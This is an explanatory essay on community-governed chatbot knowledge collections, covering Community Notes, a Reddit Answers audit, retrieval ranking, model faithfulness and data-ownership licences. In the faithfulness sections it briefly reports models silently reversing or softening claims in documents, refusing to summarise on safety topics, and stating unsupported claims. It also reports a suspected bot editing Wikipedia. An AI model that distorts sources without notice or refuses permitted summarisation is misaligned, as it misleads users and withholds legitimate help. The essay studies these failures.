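X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at X's parent company, SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a year later the number of notes shown broadly each day had grown by 86.0%. That figure combines notes by people and AI, and there was no comparison group, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. But AI probably made a large contribution, because 42% of posts with a helpful note in June 2026 had no note from a human writer. Another 30% had no AI note, so people were still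 covering posts that the models missed.

The company's AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes that month while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. It saves ratings by predicting which posts are worth a note, filtering its drafts, and deleting published notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Software now selects much of what people can rate, though people still decide what readers see. A note that three early raters dislike may disappear before anyone who knows the subject finds it.

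X has also tried "collaborative notes", for which a model writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the model decides which suggestions to use. De, Slaughter and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The model adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording or formatting, but only 1.2% of those expressing a value judgment.

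Revision generally improved the collaborative notes, but only 1.8% of them reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. De and colleagues think a shortage of ratings is a major reason. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision also had to collect new ratings, and only 40.9% of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder, since most had attracted no other notes.

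For a chatbot's collection, a model could turn members' stories or a long leaflet into short entries for people to rate. Experience with collaborative notes suggests doing most of the editing before asking for ratings, because volunteers may not return to judge every draft. Members should also be able to overrule the model when it rejects a suggestion, especially one about values.

### Small groups of reviewers

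The Icelandic project on EU membership would suit bridging fairly well because its subject has two recognisable sides. A list of news sources approved by both supporters and opponents of membership would be harder to dismiss as partisan. But many community projects lack such a clear divide or enough people to rate everything.

Community Notes draws on hundreds of thousands of raters. A parents' group with 200 new items a month would need 2,000 ratings to give each item ten. At ten minutes per rating, that would take 333 hours a month, compared with 67 hours if two reviewers checked each item. Each person would also have to rate many items before the algorithm could place their views on a spectrum.

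Goyal and colleagues reduce the number of ratings needed by giving more weight to people whose ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, tend to track notes' overall scores. On heavily rated notes from before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to estimate a note's score equally well. The same saving would cut the parents' 333 hours to between 200 and 247. However, the researchers had 45 million ratings from which to work out whose ratings should count more, and a small group would have a few thousand at best.

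A simpler solution is to name the groups in advance instead of having software infer them. For a page on infant feeding, the organisers could ask five parents who breastfed and five who used formula, and require a majority of each group to approve. Everyone can then see why an item passed or failed. But whoever draws up the groups gains power, and single votes matter a lot. With five people in each group, one changed vote moves the midpoint score by 0.1. Like open discussion, this procedure is best saved for the few decisions that affect many answers.

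### Disagreements that don't follow one line

The algorithm places everyone on a single line. This is a fair simplification for US politics, and Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in Congress. But parents might split differently over each of feeding, trust in hospitals and vaccination.

The algorithm finds whichever division best explains the ratings, and that division doesn't have to be political. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, gives an example in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. In a country with a strong liberal–conservative divide, contributors might rate notes according to their feelings about a football star, and the Board warns that the algorithm could then bridge the wrong division. In a parents' group, an item could be approved by both breastfeeding and formula-feeding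 parents but still divide those who trust the hospital from those who don't.

Experts told the Board that an algorithm could handle several divisions at once. However, each added dimension needs more ratings to estimate. In the Birdwatch pilot, adding a second dimension reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Some experts also replied that the algorithm isn't supposed to capture every disagreement, and that finding limited agreement is still useful.

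If a group doesn't divide in any consistent way, the factors will explain very little, and the score will be close to an ordinary average adjusted for generous raters. Bridging would then do little harm but add little to a simple vote.

### Facts that shouldn't need both sides

Bridging measures whether people with different views find something helpful, and a true statement can fail that test. Whether two medicines are safe to take together, for example, doesn't depend on whether opposing groups like the answer. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. In 74% of cases, X never showed the note.

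Defenders can reply that the approved notes are usually right. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. Together, the two findings suggest that bridging is better at keeping out bad material than at letting in all the good material. A collection filtered this way would tend to have gaps on the subjects people argue about.

Sorting statements by type avoids most of this problem, because a pharmacist can then approve the medicine entry without a vote. Bridging is more useful for choices that evidence can't settle, such as which charities to recommend or how to introduce a page on stopping breastfeeding.

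Even there, requiring approval from both camps can filter out too much. "Breastfeeding is worth continuing even if you hate it" will never get that approval, and neither will the opposite view, but readers may want to see both. The group could put the two views in one entry and ask raters whether it presents the disagreement fairly, which parents can agree on even if they disagree about breastfeeding.

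### Slow and reversible decisions

Agreement across groups takes time. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports a median of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. ISD also looked at false claims about two US hurricanes. Only 10% of the widely shared claims in its sample received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

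This delay matters more for social media posts, which get most of their views in the first hours, than for a collection that people consult for months. Fifteen hours would have been quick for ASHABot's nurse-midwives. For urgent changes, such as a medicine recall or a clinic closing, a project can authorise one reviewer to suspend an entry at once and hold the vote afterwards.

Community Notes can also lose their approval after X displays them. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status, more often when the post was about health or politics. Ratings surged once a note became public. People with views like the note writer's gave it more support, while people with opposing views rated it down.

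Some of this is organised. A channel on the messaging app Telegram asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a factual note, and the note lost its helpful status within about a day, according to *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors".

If voting on a chatbot's collection stayed open, a user could get different advice from one day to the next even though no facts had changed. A project could close the vote after two weeks and reopen it only when someone presents new evidence. This would delay some corrections, which is another reason to let a reviewer suspend dangerous entries.

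### Knowledge that most raters don't share

Bridging gave the 40 people in the first example as much weight as the 160 because the 40 were together at one end of the line. It does not give this extra weight to a minority whose members are spread across both sides.

Suppose 200 parents are evenly divided over how to feed babies, and each side includes 10 parents who need an interpreter at the clinic. Someone proposes the entry "Interpreters are easy to get". All 20 parents who need one know this is false and rate it unhelpful. Of the 90 other parents on each side, 72 have no reason to doubt it and rate it helpful. Approval is therefore 72% on both sides. With the same simplified factors as before, the entry scores 0.72, which is higher than note B's score.

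A correction would score only 0.36 if 9 of the 10 on each side supported it but only 27 of the other 90 did. Nobody in this example is prejudiced, and most parents just don't know. The Oversight Board describes a worse case, in which two groups that disagree about everything else share a prejudice against a third, so material that expresses the prejudice can win support from both. South Asian organisations writing about Community Notes in India gave the Board some evidence of this, though the Board cautions that the evidence is limited.

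Methods that make bridging more efficient could worsen the problem. If the 20 parents often rate differently from everyone else, the weighting Goyal and colleagues propose would probably treat their ratings as less informative. An AI writer that learns from past ratings would be unlikely to draft their correction again.

An ordinary majority vote would also have approved the false entry, but approval by a project that advertises agreement across groups would give the entry more authority. Adding language as a second dimension might help if the 20 parents had rated enough items on which language made a difference, but there may be only a few such items.

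Treating the 20 as a separate group would work better, because none of them approve the false entry. But the project can't give every group a veto over everything. If six groups each independently accept 80% of good entries, only 26% of good entries get past all six ($0.8^6 \approx 0.26$). Letting a minority decide only on entries about its own situation avoids this, provided any member can ask for an entry to come under the rule. The parents who need interpreters could then stop the false entry and approve the correction.

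## How retrieval and rewriting change what the community approved

Even if the project approves the correction about interpreters, the software still has to find it among hundreds of passages, and the language model has to use it and reword it without losing its point. An answer can therefore misrepresent the collection even when every entry is accurate.

### An audit of Reddit Answers

Reddit Answers is Reddit's AI search tool for its own posts and comments. It writes an answer in sections, with links and a few quoted comments. Nobody approves comments for this purpose, but users vote on them, so researchers can compare what a community favoured with what the tool included in its answers.

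Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, took real posts from 20 communities, ten large and ten much smaller, that give advice on subjects such as money, health, law and parenting. They used a language model to shorten the posts into 10,000 search questions and put each question to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart. They then downloaded the discussions behind the 30,000 answers, a total of 14.68 million comments from 8,590 communities.

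The three runs often used different sources. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities and 24.6% of the time for questions from small ones. When two runs retrieved different lists of posts for a large community, the lists typically shared only about a quarter of their posts. The writing step added little variation. When the posts were identical, the answers were nearly identical in 90% of cases for large communities and 75% for small ones.

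Plain similarity search over a small collection should return the same passages when someone types the same words. But people word the same question differently, so a project should test several wordings of each question and check the retrieved passages as well as the answers.

A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and only 16–18% of the retrieved posts came from the community where the question first appeared. Questions from small communities got about two-thirds of their posts from larger ones. This may bring in useful views, but it can also mix advice that applies in different places. For example, one of the small communities covers Australian law, where advice from a big American forum could be wrong. The researchers had removed details such as nationality from most questions, which probably increased the mixing.

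A curated collection can avoid much of this if the software filters entries by place before ranking them, using the scope in each review record. However, users won't find an entry if its record lists the wrong place.

### Which comments reach the answer

Goyal and colleagues also compared comments within the same discussion to see which ones Reddit Answers listed or quoted. They report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that the tool picks a comment divided by the chance that it doesn't. The last column below shows the result of applying each ratio to a comment that would otherwise have a 10% chance of being picked. Each row compares comments one standard deviation apart, except for the two yes/no rows.

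| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score from votes | 2.88 | 24% |
| Replies directly to the post (yes/no) | 1.97 | 18% |
| Longer | 1.79 | 17% |
| More formal | 1.49 | 14% |
| More "should" and "must" | 1.07 | 11% |
| Warmer and more sociable | 0.92 | 9% |
| More about personal experience | 0.79 | 8% |
| Posted later | 0.73 | 8% |
| Marked as official by a moderator (yes/no) | 0.01 | 0.1% |

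The typical comment that the tool picked was at the 91st percentile for votes in its discussion and appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with the 45th percentile and 5.9 hours for the rest. Early comments get more votes partly because more people see them, so a high score isn't good evidence that a comment is right. Visibility explains only about 37% of the penalty for personal experience, and the rest remains among comments with similar scores and positions.

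These are correlations, which could arise because comments that answer the question directly tend to be popular, formal and useful. The results for votes, formality and experience remained when the researchers compared only direct replies to the post, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The interpreter correction would score poorly on most of these measures because it came late, it has few supporters, and parents would probably write it as an experience. A project can leave votes out of the ranking once reviewers have approved an entry, but a project with a very large collection would lose an easy way to sort good entries from mediocre ones.

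### Ranking that keeps different views

Even without votes, similarity search can return five passages with the same opinion. The usual remedy is to drop passages that closely resemble one already chosen. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can backfire, because people who disagree about the same thing often use similar words. The software might then drop the opposing view as a duplicate.

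A more direct method is to match the mix of opinions in the whole collection. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, have a language model label each document with its subject and how positive or negative it is. Their software then selects documents that bring the following distance as close to zero as possible:

$$W_1=\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\lvert P_i-Q_i\rvert\,\Delta s$$

Here $m$ is the number of opinion categories, ordered from worst to best, and $\Delta s$ is the gap between neighbouring categories. $P_i$ is the share of the collection in category $i$ or below, and $Q_i$ is the corresponding share of the selected documents.

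Suppose 40% of parents' accounts of a clinic are bad, 20% are mixed and 40% are good, and adjacent categories are 1 apart. A selection of one mixed and four good accounts has a distance of $|0.4-0|+|0.6-0.2|=0.8$ from the full set. For three mixed and two good accounts, the distance falls to 0.4 because mixed accounts are closer to bad ones than good accounts are. For two bad, one mixed and two good accounts, it is 0.

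In tests on hotel reviews, car reviews and a forum for online sellers, the version suited to each collection cut the distance by 43% to 80%, and reranking took less than a third of a second. The effect on the finished answers was smaller. Five AI judges compared answers from one version with those from ordinary retrieval on 156 questions. That version won 51, lost 8 and tied 97.

The method also requires an opinion label for every document, and it can make results less relevant. With a version meant for collections that have little on each subject, only 19% of the selected hotel reviews were about the right hotel, compared with 40% for ordinary ranking. Balancing opinions can also reduce other kinds of variety. When Agrawal and colleagues added opinion labels to the seller forum, the retrieved posts covered a wider range of opinion but fewer of the business-size categories (68% instead of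 78%).

Proportional selection doesn't protect a small minority either. If parents who need interpreters wrote 10% of the accounts, their share of five passages would be half a passage. A project could reserve a passage for these parents' accounts when the question concerns them. Like bridging, proportional selection suits opinions and experiences better than clinical facts.

### How rewriting turns testimony into advice

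Personal experience that is selected can still be lost in the rewriting. Goyal and colleagues found, on a sample of 1,000 questions, that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the answers. The lower figure presumably leaves out the quotations inside the answers, so readers still see some first-person text. Two general chatbot models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, also used few such words on the same questions (0.3% and 0.9%), so the problem isn't specific to Reddit.

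Rewording approved text can also undo the review. If a parent approved "It stopped hurting after a week for me" and the model writes "The pain usually stops after a week", the answer contains a clinical claim that no doctor has checked.

Some of the tool's statements had no visible source. The researchers split its answers into 2,000 claims and had two AI checkers look for support in the comments. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims and the other found none for 11.0%. Both found none for the same 8.7%. The true rate is uncertain because the checkers disagreed so often.

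The wording matters because it influences readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment on four public issues in which people who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, compared with people who saw none. Their attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page.

The safest way to preserve testimony is to keep the model from rewriting it. The model can select which account to use, and ordinary software can then paste the stored text into the answer. This makes answers longer, and one vivid story may influence a reader more than it should. Exact words can also identify the person who gave the account, so that person should specifically agree to be quoted.

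### When the collection contradicts the model's training

A model can also receive the right passage but answer from what it learned in training. Recent tests differ on how often this happens, mainly because their questions cover different things.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 trivia questions, each accompanied by one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already answered from memory earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to about 85% and 84%, and to about 71% for the best-known facts. A chatbot should therefore search its collection before it first answers, not only when the user objects.

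Instructions had an even larger effect. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. Rephrasing the question alone changed a model's reliance on memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models generally relied more on memory, so a project that switches to a bigger model should repeat its tests.

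Models seem to be less faithful on sensitive subjects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how 22 versions of various models summarised pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim that fitted the model's training and the other made the opposite claim. Every safety-trained model summarised the opposing document less faithfully, by up to 32 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 67% of the opposing documents faithfully. On safety-related subjects it often refused openly, whereas one version of Tulu 3 often reversed the claim without any notice to the reader.

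Seven models were unfaithful to 37–46% of 328 real posts containing health misinformation, mostly by softening the posts' claims. Softening a false claim may help readers, but the danger for a community collection is that a model will also soften true claims that contradict what officials published. A model trained on the city's statements about Flint's water might have softened residents' reports, although the study didn't test such a case.

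Instructing models to be faithful raised the typical model's score by about 9 points but lowered the scores of five of the 15. One of those five had been reporting the claim and adding a separate disclaimer, which the researchers count as faithful, but the instruction forbade the disclaimer. A better instruction would be to report the entry as written and put any disagreement in a separate sentence. The model could still cast doubt on something the community approved, but readers could at least see that it had done so.

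A chatbot strictly instructed to use only the collection will repeat the collection's mistakes, such as the eye hospital's phone number with an extra digit. It may also follow an irrelevant passage, as some Knoll users found.

### When approved entries disagree or don't have the answer

The hospital's directory might give the clinic's closing time as 6pm, while a parent's entry gives 8pm. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this kind of conflict on 13 openly available models, using invented facts and sources. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's version was repeated, all 13 preferred it to the government's, even though the repetition added no new source.

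In this example, the chatbot might therefore follow the directory even if the parent called yesterday, or follow the parent's version only because the collection contains it twice. Nine of the 13 models also failed to identify the conflict as unresolved, giving "Can't be answered" a probability of 12% or less when it was an option. The models were fairly small and the test was multiple choice, so current chatbots may do better.

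Reviewers can reduce these problems by deleting duplicates and linking conflicting entries so that the software always retrieves both. They can also put both views in a single entry, as the eye hospital could have done with its conflicting advice on washing hair. This takes reviewers' time, and it can make a fringe view look as well supported as the usual one, so the entry should include the reason for each view.

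When the collection doesn't contain the answer, the chatbot should decline to give one. *Thomson* (2026) describes FaithEval, a test with 2,400 questions whose documents lack a needed detail and 1,500 whose documents contradict each other. To pass, a model must answer "unknown" to the first kind and point out the conflict in the second. A parents' group could write 20 questions like these for its own collection, such as one about Sunday hours when the entry covers only weekdays.

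A partial answer often works better than a refusal, because a refusal may send people to a chatbot with worse sources. For example, a chatbot that has only weekday hours can give those, say that it doesn't have the Sunday hours, and tell the reviewers what is missing.

### What readers see of the source

Readers can catch some of these errors if the interface shows where a statement came from. *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (Wang, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChatCommunity, a chatbot for people learning data science. It answers from posts on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Below each answer, it shows previews of the posts it used, with the author's name and picture, the date, and the number of votes, views and comments.

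In a session of 60 to 90 minutes, 28 students each did four tasks, using a different method for each. They then rated statements about the method from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

| Method | "The information is reliable" | "I felt very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatCommunity | 6.50 | 6.43 |
| Same chatbot without previews or search controls | 5.21 | 5.36 |
| GPT-4o without Kaggle posts | 4.64 | 4.57 |
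| Browsing Kaggle | 5.07 | 3.89 |

ChatCommunity had significantly higher ratings than every other method. Students also got better grades with it than with GPT-4o or browsing, but its lead over the version without previews could have been due to chance. Twenty-two of the 28 students clicked through to Kaggle, where they read 77 posts in total, and two of them voted for posts.

The ratings measure how much students trusted the answers, but the researchers didn't check whether the answers were trustworthy. The ratings also can't be attributed to the previews alone, because the full version let students choose how many posts to use and rank them by relevance, votes or views. Sixteen students switched the ranking to votes, which would tend to favour posts that were already popular.

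Twelve of the students then compared four ways of showing sources, and all twelve preferred previews to references inside the text. They also liked a summary of how many posts supported each solution, which would be a simple way for a parents' group to show disagreement.

People probably check sources less in ordinary use than in a paid session with a task to solve. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. They were satisfied even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

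The kind of evidence the interface shows also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the full document, the retrieved passages, and supporting text written by a language model as aids for judging AI answers, 70% of which were correct. People with the model-written text trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers. A project should therefore show the approved passage, not a model's explanation of why the answer is right.

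Because so few readers click, the most useful details should appear beside the statement, for example "Parent volunteer called, 5 November 2026". Software can copy this from the review record, so the model can't change the date. The label takes up space, and someone has to keep the records current. The label should be attached only to the approved passage, not to the whole answer.

### One thread, rewritten badly and well

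In this invented thread, a parent asks whether the county clinic is any good for help with feeding. The "latch" is the way a baby takes hold of the breast.

| Comment | Votes |
|---|---|
| You should call the clinic. They fix the latch in one visit. | 41 |
| I went twice in October. It hurt less, but I still cried at every feed. | 9 |
| I waited five weeks for an interpreter. By then I'd stopped breastfeeding. | 2 |
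| I called on 12 November. The wait for a first visit is now eight days, not two. | 1 |

A bad answer would be:

> Parents recommend the county clinic, which can usually fix latching problems in one visit. Appointments are available within two days. Some mothers may find feeding emotionally challenging.

The answer presents one parent's recommendation as everyone's, and no source supports the word "usually". It gives the old waiting time, which probably came from a leaflet, and leaves out the interpreter. It also replaces a mother who cried at every feed with "some mothers" who "may" find it challenging.

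A better answer would be:

> Parents' experiences of the county clinic differ. One recommends it and says staff fix the latch in one visit. Another wrote, "I went twice in October. It hurt less, but I still cried at every feed." A third wrote, "I waited five weeks for an interpreter. By then I'd stopped breastfeeding." When a parent called on 12 November 2026, the wait for a first visit was eight days. The collection doesn't give the current wait for an interpreter.

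This version is almost three times as long, at 78 words compared with 27. A parent reading it at 3am may want only the phone number, so the chatbot could put that first and let her open the accounts if she wants. A doctor might also add a line on where to get help with low mood, since crying at every feed can be a sign of depression.

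## Rules for ownership, decisions and appeals

Suppose the hospital wants the county's chatbot to give only the clinic's phone number, and the parents want it to show the three accounts as well. The parents govern the collection only if the hospital has to carry out their decision.

A community that governs a chatbot's knowledge source needs written rules on six matters: who owns the material, who may join, who sets the vetting standard, who can remove an entry or switch the chatbot off, who hears appeals, and who pays. A community can have full power over some of these and none over others, so readers learn little from the label "community-governed" unless they know which powers it covers.

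### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some for centuries. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that such resources were doomed, because a herder on a shared pasture gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, whereas real communities often limit who may use a resource and how much they take. In 1990 she published eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tend to share.

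*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI. The right-hand column below lists a possible rule for the parents' collection based on each principle.

| Principle | Rule for the collection |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A public register lists every document, and the charter defines who may vote |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match use to contribution | The hospital, which relies on the collection most, pays the reviewers |
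| People affected can change the rules | Parents vote on the vetting criteria and the chatbot's instructions |
| Monitors who answer to the community | Two parents compare 20 answers a month with the collection |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | A careless reviewer gets a warning, then a supervisor, then a suspension |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Anyone can appeal by phone or text message, free of charge |
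| Outside authorities respect the right to organise | The hospital signs a contract to carry out the board's decisions |
| Nested layers in large systems | The county group keeps local entries, and a national group keeps those on medicines |

The analogy with fisheries is imperfect because, unlike catching a fish, reading a leaflet leaves it available to others. But reviewers' time is limited. If 10,000 people a month use the chatbot and one in 200 reports a possible error, reviewers get 50 reports, which take about 8 hours at 10 minutes each. Ten times as many users would mean 83 hours of work, even if nobody added a document. The group therefore needs rules that protect reviewers' time more than it needs rules that limit reading.

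The other difference is that in a fishing village, the people who fish also make the rules and can see each other's boats. Most of a collection's users are strangers, and its heaviest user may be an AI company the group has never dealt with. The group can suspend a careless reviewer, but it has no escalating penalties for the company. Garrido-Merchán rates penalties among the least developed parts of shared AI projects generally, though he calls his ratings a map and not a measurement.

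Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy sorts projects by the layer they share (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, or energy) and by which of Ostrom's eight principles they put into practice. Of the 40 possible combinations, he identifies ten common types of project. He concludes that a group controlling only one layer is vulnerable at all the others. He bases this on published descriptions of projects and didn't track which ones survived, but the weakness is easy to see in the parents' case, where they could own every document while the hospital controls the search software and an AI company controls the model.

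### Who owns the material

In most countries, a parent owns the copyright in the wording of her account as soon as she writes it. A collection of 500 documents can therefore have hundreds of owners, and the group needs permission from each to edit and share the text. Copyright doesn't cover the facts in an account, so any chatbot may state in its own words that the clinic closes at 8pm.

Contributors can pool their rights in a trust or a cooperative. In a trust, a trustee has a legal duty to use the rights in the contributors' interest. A trust suits people who are too ill or busy for meetings, but if they can't instruct the trustee, their only power is to leave. Members of a cooperative own it and vote on its rules, so it needs enough of them to take part.

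Indigenous peoples have developed some of the most detailed rules for owning information collectively. First Nations in Canada use four principles known as OCAP:

- Ownership: the community owns information about itself as a group, in the way that a person owns information about themselves.
- Control: the community decides how others collect and use the information.
- Access: members can get at the information wherever it is.
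- Possession: the community physically holds the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2019 CARE principles apply to Indigenous peoples everywhere. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A company that uses a people's stories should be able to show how that people benefits, and the people's own institutions should decide whether the company can use them.

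CARE complements the earlier FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, by addressing who makes decisions about the data. The two support each other, because a community can't govern data it can't find. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that New Zealand's universities have no internal system for tracking the research data they hold about Māori, so neither the universities nor Māori can account for it. A chatbot project could avoid this problem by keeping a register of each document's origin and conditions of use.

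A parents' group can adopt these rules, but it lacks the legal standing that Indigenous peoples have. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) points out that Indigenous peoples are rights holders with decision-making authority under constitutional and international law, not merely an interest group. A hospital that ignores a parents' group may be acting wrongly, but it usually isn't breaching a treaty.

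### A working licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand's Far North, has written its own licences for its language tools, called Kaitiakitanga licences after the Māori word for guardianship. People who use its pronunciation app, Rongo, share recordings of their speech. Under the app's licence, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of those recordings and may use them to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and help to revive the language. It also forbids anyone to use its transcription tool, Kaituhi, to build Māori datasets or language models. The station fears that opening its tools and data to everyone would let outsiders colonise Māori again through digital technology.

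Contributors trust the station to judge whether uses fit the licence, instead of voting on each one. This is quicker but depends heavily on who runs the station. Te Hiku describes the licence as unfinished and expects to change it. A parents' group that changed its licence would need to decide whether the new terms apply to old contributions. Asking the contributors again would be fairer.

### What the community can enforce after a company has the text

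The answer depends on whether the company looks up the text when someone asks a question or has already trained a model on it. US courts are still deciding how copyright applies to each use. The main issue is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

In its October brief in the OpenAI copyright case, the Wikimedia Foundation accepts training but objects to retrieval that ignores a page's licence. It argues that fair use shouldn't be "a green light to snub licensing terms" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). According to Rijo, the Foundation also argues that merely copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a use under copyright law, which would make it harder to object before an answer appears. The US government filed a brief in September supporting OpenAI on training, but the brief has only advisory weight, according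 to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on 6 November but still had to rule on fair use.

| Protection | When a chatbot retrieves the text | After a model has trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Grounds for a public complaint, but no legal force alone | The same |
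| OCAP | The community can refuse access if it holds the data | Nothing, unless a law or contract adds it |
| Open licence that requires credit | Credit, if courts decide that retrieval isn't fair use | Probably nothing in the US if training is fair use |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku can cut off a user of its tools who breaks the terms | A possible claim against someone who accepted the terms |
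| Signed contract | The community can sue, and can demand deletion of stored copies | Compensation, or whatever else the contract provides |

None of these protections removes what a model has already learned. Azin and colleagues report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which prohibits unauthorised data mining, once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it. Deletion would stop further downloads from those repositories but wouldn't change models already trained on the data.

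Holding the data is therefore the strongest protection. Te Hiku turned down corporate offers to buy its recordings, and companies can't train on recordings they don't have. A parents' group could publish clinic hours for any chatbot to use and keep personal accounts on a server that only its own chatbot can search. But parents who ask a different chatbot won't benefit from those accounts.

If the chatbot runs on a company's model, the software sends that company the retrieved passages with every question, even when the text is stored on a private server. The hospital's contract with the company should forbid training on the passages and set a date for deleting them. One model for such a contract is the *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template* from Far North District Council in New Zealand, which keeps cultural and mapping data as the exclusive property of the local Māori people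 and limits what outsiders may use or retain.

### Who may join and who sets the standard

A project can let anyone contribute but needs a narrower rule for who votes. AI has made this harder, because a contributor may not be a person. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited other pages. Editors have traditionally trusted newcomers who write coherently and seem to know their subject. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) quotes Sage Ross, a longtime editor, who says that AI text makes these signals unreliable. He adds that obscure articles have become targets for manipulation because chatbots pick up new edits quickly.

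English Wikipedia's editors had been dealing with a growing number of AI-related reports, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March they accepted a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article text. The previous rule had only prohibited using them to create new articles from scratch. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support.

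Earlier proposals had failed even though editors agreed that something had to change. Some found the drafts too vague and others too rigid, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). The ban that passed still lets editors use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided that it adds no content, and to translate articles from other languages. David Lovett, a veteran editor, thought the rule was still too lenient.

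Enforcing Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated articles takes judgment because some people naturally write like a chatbot. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors shouldn't reject an article for its style alone. They should check whether it complies with the main content policies and look at the contributor's recent edits.

A few dozen volunteers used their power to change the rules of one of the world's most visited websites. But that power applies only on the site, so a chatbot that retrieves an article can still have a model rewrite every sentence of it.

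A parents' group could adopt a similar rule. A model could correct spelling and shorten a story, and the person who told it would approve the result before reviewers saw it. To keep out bots and campaigners, the group could require each new voter to speak to an existing member by phone. A parent who needs to stay anonymous could have a doula or support worker vouch for her.

### Who writes the chatbot's instructions

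The vetting standard covers the documents, but the operator's instructions also shape every answer. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) is an attempt to let a community control such instructions. Mushkani worked with groups in Montréal, including disability advocates, immigrant support services and organisations for older people. The groups wrote 443 prompts, which are short texts describing places in the city and what people value in them. Mushkani then expanded these to 3,317 by adding paraphrases and new scenarios.

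He compared three sets of rules. In the open version, anyone with an account could add a prompt, and maintainers removed only spam and unsafe material. In the curated version, maintainers applied a public checklist and quotas for each group and topic. The veto version also let organisations representing minorities flag a harmful output, which took the prompt out of use until a review.

A language model chose between left-leaning, right-leaning and compromise options on disputed questions about streets, transport and public space. When given one person's strongly worded prompt, it chose the compromise 24% of the time.

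| | One author | Open | Curated | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the compromise | 24% | 48–52% | 48–52% | 48–52% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.35 | – | 4.92 | 5.48 |
| Hours to fix a harmful output, in a simulated log | – | 30.5 | 11.8 | 5.6 |

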